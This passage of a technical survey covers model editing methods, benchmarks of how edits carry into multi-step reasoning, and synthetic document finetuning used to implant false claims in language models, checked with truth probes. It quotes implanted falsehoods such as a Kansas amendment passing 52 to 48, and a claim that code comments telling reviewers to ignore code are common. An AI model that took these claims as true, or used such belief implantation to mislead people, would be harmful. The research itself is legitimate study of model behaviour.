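This method shows that an edit is an addition large enough to find and subtract, but not whether the edited model can still use the old fact. Subtracting the update restores the original matrix, which produces the old answer no matter how thoroughly the edit had suppressed it.

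### One mask for unrelated edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* tests whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. A mask assigns a zero or a one to each weight in the edited matrix. Weights assigned a zero are set to zero, and the rest keep their edited values. The researchers trained one mask for each model and editing method, using a loss that rewards making the old object more probable than the new one, removing few weights, and keeping the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model.

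For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they used 1,000 simultaneous edits for training and another 1,000 for testing, and masked only the last edited layer. An edit counts as reversed if the old object becomes more probable than the new one. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model and method | Weights removed from the masked layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
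|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ROME | 10.0 | 90 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 15.3 | 87 | 68 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5 | 82 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 8.8 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 7.9 | 88 | 70 |

The study's summary figure of over 70 per cent for unseen edits slightly overstates the Qwen results. However, unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the true object in only about 78 per cent of CounterFact cases, so 82 per cent is about the most one could expect from undoing the edits. On ten relations absent from the training data, the ROME masks still reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in Llama 3.2.

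A single mask can reverse both the Darrieux edit and the edit that moves Gazi University to Glasgow only if the two edits depend on some of the same positions in the matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 74.6 per cent of the weights leading to one of the 1,600 output entries, but less than 10 per cent for most entries. ROME's update is the column v* − Wk times a row, so each output entry corresponds to one entry of that column. The target vectors v* for different facts therefore probably have a component in common, which would explain the overlap.

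Each edit must contain more than that component, because one edited model answers "English" and another "Glasgow". The mask is evidence that edits share a way of overriding the old answer, but each edit may also store information specific to its fact.

Keeping the mask in place during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. The researchers conclude that edits need the masked weights, but more than a third of edits succeeded without them. The researchers don't report the same test with a random mask of equal size, which would show how much of the drop comes from just having fewer weights available.

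In an experiment in the study's appendix, setting about 40 per cent of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix to zero, starting with the largest regardless of how much the edit had changed them, reversed about 90 per cent of edits. Restoring the same weights to their original values was far less effective. The old answer therefore seems to depend little on what that matrix originally contained, and probably comes largely from other layers. If so, the edit suppresses the fact without overwriting it, because most of the fact was never in the edited weights.

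### Excess attention to the edited subject

*One Mask to Rule Them All* identifies excess attention as the shared mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the answer's score as it did for an ordinary fact. Later attention layers also contributed much more, while the contributions of later feed-forward blocks changed little. The mask removed the extra contribution from attention.

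This measure does not directly show that the model attends more to the subject, because a head can add more to a score by passing on a stronger vector with the same attention weight. Any successful reversal would also reduce that contribution, whatever caused it.

Wang and colleagues provide the more direct evidence, because they measured the attention weights. They also checked whether the size of the change at the subject's name could explain the unwanted answers. On prompts about the subject's other relations, the size of the change correlated with the edit target's probability at only 0.31, half the correlation for the shift in attention. They suggest that the editing objective shapes the subject's vector so that later layers give it too much weight.

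Restoring the original attention weights made the edit target less probable and raised the probability of the right answers by 28.6 per cent on one test and 739.2 per cent on the other. The model had therefore kept at least some knowledge of these facts, which the edit was not supposed to change, but failed to use it because its attention had shifted.

This experiment doesn't show that the same is true of the fact the edit replaced. But the larger causal effect at the subject's name in *Causal Path Alignment* and the results of the mask both fit that explanation. Standard edits probably succeed in large part through excess attention, though the penalty Wang and colleagues added reduced that attention with almost no loss of efficacy.

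### Holding both answers

Recovering the old answer from an edited model shows that the edit did not erase it, but does not show how well the model learned the new one. A person who learns that a friend has moved can usually still recall the old address, and this does not mean they learned the new one only superficially. A model could also hold both answers, and for some edits it should. In Xie and colleagues' main example, the edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and a well-informed model should still know that Biden held the office.

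In ordinary training, as in model editing, a shared component of the weight change can hide old facts that are still recoverable. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model that seemed to forget old facts while learning new ones. Its recall of the old facts fell as low as 17 per cent. Removing the part of the weight change that acted on a direction common to the model's keys raised recall to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 training steps, the same removal raised recall from 55 to 91 per cent, so some real loss had also occurred.

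A better sign of a shallow edit would be that it is easier to remove than an ordinary fact. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive later finetuning less well than facts from pre-training. It suggests that an edit is concentrated in the layer it changed, while an ordinary fact is spread over many layers. The model also learned ordinary facts from many differently worded texts, which helps them last.

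The effect of finetuning on edits varies widely. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) trained edited models on unrelated tasks such as commonsense questions. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on zsRE, finetuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, cut efficacy from 93.2 to 50.5 per cent. But after 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, finetuning all the weights cut efficacy only from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent.

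## Whether the new fact carries into other wordings and into reasoning

If an edit has integrated a fact into a language model, the model should give the same answer however the question is worded and whatever text comes before it. It should also change its answers to other questions that depend on the fact.

One example comes from MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions. An edit changes the citizenship of the football coach Fernando Santos from Portugal to the United Kingdom, and the test asks who is head of state in the country of which he is a citizen. The answer takes two steps, from Santos to his country and from the country to its head of state. Before the edit, it is Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa. The benchmark lists Elizabeth II as the British head of state, so after this edit it should be Elizabeth II. Different wrong answers suggest different faults:

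| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Elizabeth II | The model used the new citizenship in the second step |
| Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa | The edit had no effect on this question |
| United Kingdom | The edit target displaced the final answer |

The benchmark also includes a second edit to this chain, which makes Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. That edit is harder for the model to use because "United Kingdom" does not appear in the question, so the model has to work out the country internally before it can apply the edited fact.

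### The first tests of consequences

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only chains whose separate facts GPT-J could recall. They edited one or more facts in each chain and asked about its end in three wordings. One right answer out of three was enough to pass. The results for GPT-J on 3,000 chains with false edits, in per cent, were:

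| Method | Recalled every fact in the chain | Answered the multi-step question | Answered it with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods hard-code new facts into a model without integrating them. The edited models' results should be compared with the unedited model's 40 per cent, since GPT-J often failed to combine facts it knew even before editing. By that comparison, editing with ROME still removed more than four fifths of the model's ability to combine facts when it answered directly, and about half when it wrote out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning helps because the model can then use the intermediate answer in the text.

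The same model did much better when the new facts stayed outside its weights. Zhong and colleagues kept the facts in a searchable list and had unedited GPT-J split each question into parts and check each part against the list. It answered 38.9 per cent of the questions correctly.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits to test a wider range of consequences. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Six kinds of question follow:

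- Logical generalization: is Prince now a sibling of Carminowe?
- Compositionality I: what is the profession of Prince's sibling?
- Compositionality II: who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)?
- Subject aliasing: who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson?
- Preservation: is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling?
- Relation specificity: does Prince still have the same mother?

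The scores cover only edits that worked and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. Average accuracy was still only 38 to 66 per cent across models and methods. On random facts, Llama 7B scored 48.7 per cent after ROME edits. The unedited model scored 82.5 per cent when its prompt began with "Imagine that" and the new fact.

Aliases were the exception, with accuracy of at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. This is evidence against the narrowest kind of shortcut, in which the new answer depends on the exact spelling of the subject's name. CounterFact cannot be used to test for this shortcut because its paraphrases keep the name.

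Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 of the failures that followed ROME edits to Llama by the answer the model gave. The model kept the old answer in 20.5 per cent of them, wrote something like "unknown" in 45 per cent, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. Most of these edits therefore changed the answer to the related question, but not to the correct one.

Counting only successful edits also makes methods hard to compare. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the first check, depending on the model and method.

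### Where the chain breaks

Much of the trouble comes from where the edit is. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME on GPT-J to change either the first or the second fact behind a two-step question. They repeated this at several layers, and also put copies of one edit in six layers at once. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

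| Edited layer | First fact edited: reworded question | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: reworded question | Second fact edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| Six layers | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

When the edit changed the second fact in a two-step question, later layers worked better, even though edits there carried over less well to rewordings. In the Santos chain, the model must first reach "United Kingdom". If it does so above layer 5, an edit to that country's head of state in layer 5 comes too early to have any effect. Copying the edit into several layers largely solves this problem, so edits to second facts fail more because of their location than because of their objective. But using six copies reduced subject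 specificity on CounterFact to 17.0 per cent, compared with 76.3 for a single edit in layer 5, and made the generated text repetitive.

The decline on reworded questions has a different cause. He and colleagues compared the subject's key in the original prompt with its key in a reworded one. The cosine similarity between the two keys fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, so an edit in a late layer often receives a key it wasn't computed for.

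When the first fact was the edited one, the new answer tended to crowd out the final answer. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building. Asked which country the tallest building is in, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". He and colleagues measured this by striking the intermediate answer from the model's predictions and counting again. After edits in layer 5, the number of right answers rose from 85 to 121. In the unedited model it rose only from 121 to 125. (The 85 is more than the accuracy in the table implies, so they probably scored the two analyses differently.)

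In many of these failures, the right final answer ranked just below the edit target. The model had carried the new fact into the second step, but the edit had made the target so likely that it outranked the right answer. EVOKE's two-step questions detect the same shortcut.

### Newer editors

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, compared older and newer methods on a corrected version of MQuAKE. Accuracy on GPT-2 XL, in per cent, was:

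| Method | Edited fact alone | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT | 46.8 | 8.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| LoRA finetuning | 52.9 | 25.6 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 |
| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 |

CaKE finetunes the model on generated multi-step examples that use the new fact. Zhao and colleagues' MCircKE trains it on only the edited statement, and changes only the parts of the network that contribute most to answering multi-step questions. On GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3 per cent, against 23.2 for ROME.

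MCircKE still trains the model to produce one new output, so it is hard to attribute the failures of ROME and AlphaEdit to that objective alone. But MCircKE has a large advantage because it finds the relevant parts of the model by tracing a multi-step prompt built from the test case's own facts. A user would therefore have to know in advance which questions the edit should affect. Zhao and colleagues also checked for side effects with general knowledge tests, which would not show whether the model now gives the edit target when asked other questions about the subject.

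Some recent scores look much better because they come from an easier test. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted a success on MQuAKE whenever Llama 3 8B gave the new final answer a higher probability than the old one. By this measure, the unedited model already scored 29.2 per cent, while ROME scored 42.0, AlphaEdit 40.2 and finetuning on the whole statement 71.7. Finetuning scored 5.6 per cent when the output had to match the new answer exactly.

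*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses the same lenient measure. Its method edits a fact together with the other changed facts in the chain. On a test of only 200 questions, it improved on the best earlier method by 9.4 per cent in relative terms.

### Shortcuts that were there before the edit

A model may return the old final answer after an edit because it never used the intermediate fact. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked which continent will host the next Olympic Games. If its training text often mentioned those Games together with Asia, the model can answer "Asia" without first identifying Japan as the host. It will then still answer "Asia" after an edit changes the host to France.

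This shortcut comes from pretraining and remains after the edit. In the Santos chain, it would produce "Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa", because the model links the coach directly to the Portuguese president. A shortcut created by the edit would instead produce "United Kingdom".

Ju and colleagues searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that mention the starting entity and the old final answer of each MQuAKE chain, and found some for more than two thirds of the 3,000 chains. For a question about the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, these were "Twitter" and "United States of America", which appeared together more than 35,000 times. They then looked for chains in which the edited model recalled each individual fact but still gave the old final answer to at least one wording of the question. With ROME, this happened in 14.6 per cent of cases in GPT-J and 24.1 per cent in Llama 2 7B. It was more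 common when the starting entity and old answer often appeared together. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of all failures to pretraining shortcuts.

That share is probably too high. A model that reasons step by step also returns the old answer if the edit fails to act on an entity the question doesn't name, which often happened when He and colleagues edited the second fact. Entities that often appear together also tend to be famous, which could affect the results in other ways.

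Ju and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the shortcut. For chains whose ends appeared together more than ten times, they found the feed-forward units that contributed most to the multi-step answer and set them to zero. In Llama 2 with ROME, failures of this type fell from 32.1 to 25.4 per cent, but successes rose only from 17.7 to 19.2 per cent. So the units help produce the old answer, but suppressing that answer seldom lets the new chain succeed.

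### Facts tied to the text before them

Cues other than the subject's name can also control whether a model recalls a new fact. Zhou and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on short passages that each contained several facts, then asked about the facts one by one. The models were much worse at recalling facts from the end of a passage than from the beginning. The drop was as large as 56 per cent on ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer.

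Zhou and colleagues call the cause "context reliance", meaning that the model has learned each fact as a continuation of the text before it. To test this, they put that text back in front of the question, making sure it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer then recovered almost completely. The text might also help by supplying clues about the topic, and giving it to an unedited model would show how much those clues help.

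The obvious remedies did not work. Training on the sentences separately helped a little with later facts but harmed recall of the first ones, perhaps because it was no longer clear whom words such as "he" referred to. Paraphrasing the passages lowered accuracy at every position, and training for more steps did not remove the decline.

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on a simplified one-layer transformer. The model predicts from two earlier tokens: p, which is relevant to the fact, and q, which is incidental. Attention combines them into a vector of length 1, which is (0.71, 0.71) if both get equal attention. Suppose p already favours an old answer with a score of 0.71, and one training step with a learning rate of 0.8 teaches the new answer. The step adds 0.8 times the combined vector to the new answer's weights, which become (0.57, 0.57).

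| Tokens present | Combined vector | Score of new answer | Score of old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| p only | (1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.71 |

The training step has credited half of the new answer to q, so without q the old answer wins. More generally, if q receives δ times as much attention as p and the old answer's score is 1/√(1 + δ²), the result holds for a learning rate η in the range

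1/(1 + δ²) < η < 1

Zhou and colleagues call context reliance an inherent consequence of gradient-based training, but the theorem shows only how it can arise. The theorem covers a single step with suitably chosen values, and with a learning rate above 1 the new answer would score highest even without q. Evidence that the dependence does arise has to come from the experiments.

Their remedy, COIN, adds a penalty to ordinary training. At each position t in the passage, it compares the model's prediction from all the preceding text with its prediction from only the last k tokens:

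L_align = average over t of KL( P(· | x₁ … xₜ) ‖ P(· | xₜ₋ₖ₊₁ … xₜ) )

With k set to 5 or 10, the model has to predict the next word from nearby text alone. A further term limits changes to the layer's outputs on ordinary Wikipedia text. COIN reduced the drop in ROUGE between the first and last facts from 41.8 to 22.9 per cent, a reduction of 45.2 per cent. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the remaining drop is due to the fixed window, since some facts need more context than others.

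These models were trained on every word of a passage, and they depended on the irrelevant cue whether training changed one block or used LoRA to change every layer. Reliance on such a cue is therefore not limited to edits that target a single output. ROME has some protection against this particular cue because it averages over random passages placed before the prompt. Training on many documents about the same claim also varies the context, and researchers test that approach partly by checking whether models use the claim in later tasks.

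### Uncertainty after a single edit

An edit can also disturb related knowledge without changing the model's top answer. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the meaning of prompts and sampled the edited model's answers. They measured aleatoric uncertainty (from ambiguity in the question) and epistemic uncertainty (from gaps in the model's knowledge). Both least-squares edits and other weight changes consistently increased uncertainty, even after a single edit that was successful by the usual measures.

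Gu and colleagues interpret the increase in uncertainty as a sign of local conflicts in the model's knowledge. They also argue mathematically that a least-squares edit cannot, in general, change its target without disturbing unrelated activity in the network. But some of the increase may be reasonable. If Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue were English, she would be less likely to have grown up in France, so a model edited to include that fact could reasonably assign a lower probability to her having grown up there. Whether the increase is a fault depends on how uncertain the model should be after the edit.

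### When nobody can say what should follow

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that an edit's correct consequences for other facts are often undefined. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so the edit doesn't determine how probable "American" should now be for Obama. Simpler edits have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live in many other places.

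RippleEdits contains conflicting expectations for the same edit. In one place, Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling, Carminowe, should leave his mother unchanged. In another, they describe a rule that gives the edited person the new sibling's mother, which would replace Prince's mother with Carminowe's. Either is a sensible way to imagine the changed world, but a model can't satisfy both.

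To get clear right answers, Hase and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. A person's place of education, for instance, affects their probable occupation. A statistical model of the same world then calculated what the transformer should believe after each edit:

P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school | person)

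where the sum runs over all schools. The edits always worked on the edited prompt. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the transformer gave the new answer in only 1 per cent of cases.

Even this standard is disputable, because the formula gives no weight to sentences that state the person's occupation directly, though the transformer was trained on such sentences. Someone who has often read that a woman is a film producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she attended a different university.

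The objection doesn't apply to several of the failures, because they don't depend on any judgement about what is likely. The edited fact is still the answer when the question is reworded, or when it omits the passage in which the model learned the fact. "United Kingdom" cannot be the name of a head of state. In the Santos chain, his change of citizenship gives no reason to think that Britain has a different head of state, so the new answer follows with certainty. Hase and colleagues themselves distinguish such certain consequences from the probable ones in their test.

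The expected answer is less certain in some MQuAKE chains. One chain makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and asks where the creator's employer has its headquarters. The expected answer is Beijing, because Watt's employer is still supposed to be the University of Glasgow, which another edit has moved there. But if Watt had made *WALL-E*, he might well have worked for Pixar instead.

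## Whether training on many documents implants a fact more deeply

One way to clarify what should follow from a new fact is to write out its consequences, which synthetic document finetuning does on a large scale. Researchers describe a world in which a chosen claim is true, have a language model write thousands of documents set in that world, and train the target model on them. This training isn't aimed at a single new output, limited to one place in the network, or designed to find the smallest change that works. If minimal changes cause shortcuts, claims implanted this way should be more robust.

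Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared document training with AlphaEdit and with prompting. Document training usually worked, while AlphaEdit largely failed. But these two methods differ in more than the size of the weight change, so this result alone doesn't show that AlphaEdit failed because its edits were minimal.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Each claim starts as a description several paragraphs long, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description can settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length. A language model then works in stages:

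1. It lists kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It proposes specific documents of each kind.
3. It writes them, at about 500 tokens each.
4. It criticises and revises each one.

Slocum and colleagues put a short tag in front of each of the 40,000 documents and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the mixture with LoRA, using added matrices of rank 64. Each model received one claim. For a document with tokens x₁ … xₙ, the loss is

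L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | tag, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens, and the model is trained to predict all of them, whereas an edit trains it to produce one short answer. Training on the documents may therefore discourage shortcuts. For example, a generated biography that makes Danielle Darrieux a native speaker of English might also mention her favourite dish, and predicting "English" there would increase the loss. Varied documents can thus supply some of the negative cases that the editing objective lacks, without anyone having to list them.

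The 24 claims fall into four groups by plausibility:

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and so repairs itself |
| Events before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
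| Events after it ends | 5 | The United States dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

For the prompting comparison, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split each description into single-sentence claims and turned each into an edit.

### Using the claim without being asked about it

Slocum and colleagues call what they measure belief depth, meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. One part of it is whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it directly. For the cake claim, they used three kinds of test:

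- In a practical task, the model writes software for a smart oven.
- A question about causal implications concerns safety rules on temperature in commercial bakeries and never mentions the claim.
- A rough estimate asks for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. Document training and prompting both led the tested model to give answers that fitted the false claims in all three kinds of test, though they worked less well for egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce such answers.

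One subtle claim is that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the model trained on documents recommended them and cited the invented research behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model gave arguments for both sides and did not mention the claim.

A model can raise its score on these tests partly by mentioning the claim more often. On causal implications, the judge is generally instructed to count an answer that leaves out the false claim as agreeing with the truth. A model that mentioned its new claim at every opportunity would therefore score well, whether or not it reasoned from the claim. Slocum and colleagues could make models mention a claim less often without much loss of belief, so frequent mentions are unlikely to explain the whole result.

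The effects of document training do not always spread this far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions, but not their behaviour in practical tasks or on loosely related questions. The documents were written to convey a general outlook rather than a specific claim, which may explain some of the difference.

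### Holding the claim under pressure

Slocum and colleagues next tried to get the models to abandon their claims. In one test, the instructions began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In other tests, the model had to look for errors in a text supporting the claim, or defend the claim over four turns against another language model.

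The document-trained models kept most claims, except some of the egregious ones, but prompted models often dropped theirs. When warned that it had learned something false, the document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, while the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated it.

The AlphaEdit model also gave the true result, but this doesn't show its edit was fragile, because AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a description without the rest. In many cases, there was no complete false belief to test. A fair test of robustness would use only claims that the edited model accepted in ordinary questioning.

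In Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning hardly changed the model's belief in claims it had learned from training documents. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim within a chain of reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases.

Two further tests bear more directly on shortcuts. Slocum and colleagues tested whether training had only created what they call a "trigger reflex", which produces the claim in response to a direct question or a keyword. They surrounded questions with up to ten distracting clauses, and belief did not fall. This rules out a reflex that depends on a clean, direct question, but not one tied to a name, because the name is still in the prompt. In the second, more telling test, models trained only on English documents gave the same answers when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or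 Korean, which a link to particular English wording could not explain.

Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model was about as easily swayed towards the false claims when the search results supported them. As with the edited models that read passages supporting their old answers, this sensitivity to outside evidence doesn't distinguish an implanted claim from an ordinary one.

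### What probes find inside the model

A model could act on a claim while internally representing it as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to label a statement as true or false. They trained it on 200 statements about unrelated topics, then applied it to the implanted claims. A claim passed if the probe labelled it as true and the fact it replaced as false.

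Except for the most egregious claims, those taught through training documents and those given in a prompt both passed this test at high rates. But prompted models abandon the same claims under pressure, so passing the test can't be strong evidence of a lasting belief.

A harder test used Llama 3.1 8B, into which the researchers had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained new probes on these claims and 20 that they had not implanted, testing each probe on one claim left out of its training. They included implanted true claims so that the probes could not succeed just by detecting that a claim had been implanted. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all five about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

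A model may believe an implanted claim even if a probe can detect it. The probe relied partly on features that respond to how normal or surprising something is, and the generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have responded to the documents' style as well as their truth.

### Claims that stay brittle and claims that intrude

Document training works worst for claims that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues showed models the full true and false descriptions side by side, belief in these egregious claims was low.

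The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted much of the outcome of training, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures. Belief usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped with egregious claims. One such claim is that programmers widely use a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. Belief in this claim was 80 per cent after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent after the same number of steps on only 2,000.

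Plain document training can also make a model bring up a claim where it's irrelevant, even though this training doesn't try to keep the weight changes minimal. A model trained on a claim about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. This resembles the failure of an edited model that gives "English" as Darrieux's favourite dish, although here the model drifts to a topic instead of inserting one word.

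The web pages and the tag are meant to limit this. Training on ordinary web pages keeps the model writing about other things. The tag cues the model to write about the claim, and the model doesn't learn to produce the tag itself because the loss excludes it. Together they removed much of the problem, but the final models still mentioned their topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

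Training on a single false claim also damaged a smaller model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. They then had the model complete a sentence about whether something was real, and measured how much more probable "real" was for 24 real things than for 24 fictional ones. Scores on three general benchmarks barely changed, so the usual checks for side effects would not have revealed the damage.

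Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on documents about up to 10,000 claims, with the relevant claim stated in the prompt each time. When given a new claim in its prompt, this model acted on it without attributing it to the prompt in 86 per cent of simple tests, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. On causal questions and rough estimates, it came close to models trained on the claim itself, except for events after the training data ended. However, it abandoned the claim more easily than those models when users pushed back. A model can therefore reason from a claim that isn't stored in its weights, so resistance to pushback is a better sign than reasoning that training has implanted a claim.

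Training on documents also does not make a model take account of everything the text states. A disclaimer at the top of every document weakened only the egregious claims, much as documents that denied a claim still taught it in *Negation Neglect*.

### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair chance

AlphaEdit can only replace one object with another in a short sentence, and the descriptions fit that format poorly. Slocum and colleagues report that their main difficulty was deciding how much context to put in each sentence. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding enough context to identify it makes the sentence longer, but AlphaEdit takes its key at the end of the subject, so a long subject or a long opening makes the key specific to that wording.

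Giving AlphaEdit more data by writing many versions of each sentence brought no consistent gain. This is some evidence that the method, and not just the amount of data, was at fault. Another possible reason is that cutting up one description produces many edits about the same subject, which may interfere with each other in AlphaEdit, as Dong and colleagues found they do in MEMIT.

The appendix also describes AlphaEdit as changing the matrix that widens the vector inside a feed-forward block, in a single layer, whereas the standard version changes the matrix that narrows it again, in several layers. The description may be mistaken, but if it is accurate, the comparison did not use AlphaEdit in its usual form.

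The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a detailed story. It is much weaker evidence about edits that change a single fact, such as a person's mother tongue, which AlphaEdit was built to make and for which it reliably produces the new answer. The comparison did not include a model trained on 40,000 documents about a CounterFact statement and then tested on negated prompts or on the subject's other relations.

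### Variety of text or freedom of the weights

Document training differs from editing in both its data and the weights it can change. Slocum and colleagues separated these two differences by keeping the method fixed and the number of texts at 40,000, while varying how many different prompts they used to generate the texts. With the fewest prompts, the texts were all paraphrases of the description.

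Variety made little difference on direct questions, but on the tests of wider use, models trained on paraphrases did much worse than those trained on varied documents. Training on paraphrases could change the weights just as freely, so that freedom alone isn't enough to make a model apply a claim widely. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that extra paraphrases did not fix MEMIT's overfitting.

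Slocum and colleagues also limited the weights while keeping the documents. They reduced the LoRA additions from rank 64 to rank 1, so that each trained matrix could change only by

W′ = W + b aᵀ

where a and b are single vectors. ROME's update has exactly this form, with a fixed by the key of one name and b by the target vector. In document training, gradient descent finds both from millions of tokens. One pass over the documents worked much less well at rank 1 than at rank 64, but ten passes restored strong belief. A rank-one change can therefore carry a deeply held claim if the training data call for it.

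This doesn't justify ROME's choice to edit a single site, because LoRA normally adds such a change to many matrices throughout the network. Rank also measures only how many directions a change uses, not how large it is. Still, the two experiments together suggest that narrow data is a more important cause than a simple weight change.

### Ordinary finetuning as an editor

If the data matter most, unrestricted training on one short statement per fact should make the model's answers reliable but may not implant the fact deeply. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on whether the answers are reliable. It shares five authors with *The Mirage of Model Editing* and uses the same realistic test, scoring edits on what the model writes freely.

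Yang and colleagues argue that finetuning looked weak in earlier comparisons because editing researchers ran it in an unusual way. Those researchers trained the model on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never went back, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Standard finetuning is breadth-first, meaning that it goes through the whole set of facts several times. After 1,000 depth-first edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 96 per cent for the last fifth of the facts but only 51 per cent for the first fifth. With breadth-first training, all five groups reached at least 97 per cent.

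That change alone raised one finetuning method's overall success on zsRE from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent. Updating on small batches instead of single facts then reduced the damage to general ability.

Yang and colleagues also tested where to train, covering 160 locations in Llama 3 8B. Nearly every one gave almost perfect success, which is further evidence that a successful edit doesn't reveal where a fact is stored. Their method, LocFT-BF, usually trains one feed-forward matrix in a later layer, and for Llama 3 it is the narrowing matrix in layer 22. After 3,000 edits to that model, the results in per cent were:

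| Method | zsRE: success | zsRE: reworded | CounterFact: success | CounterFact: irrelevant text first | General ability after zsRE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
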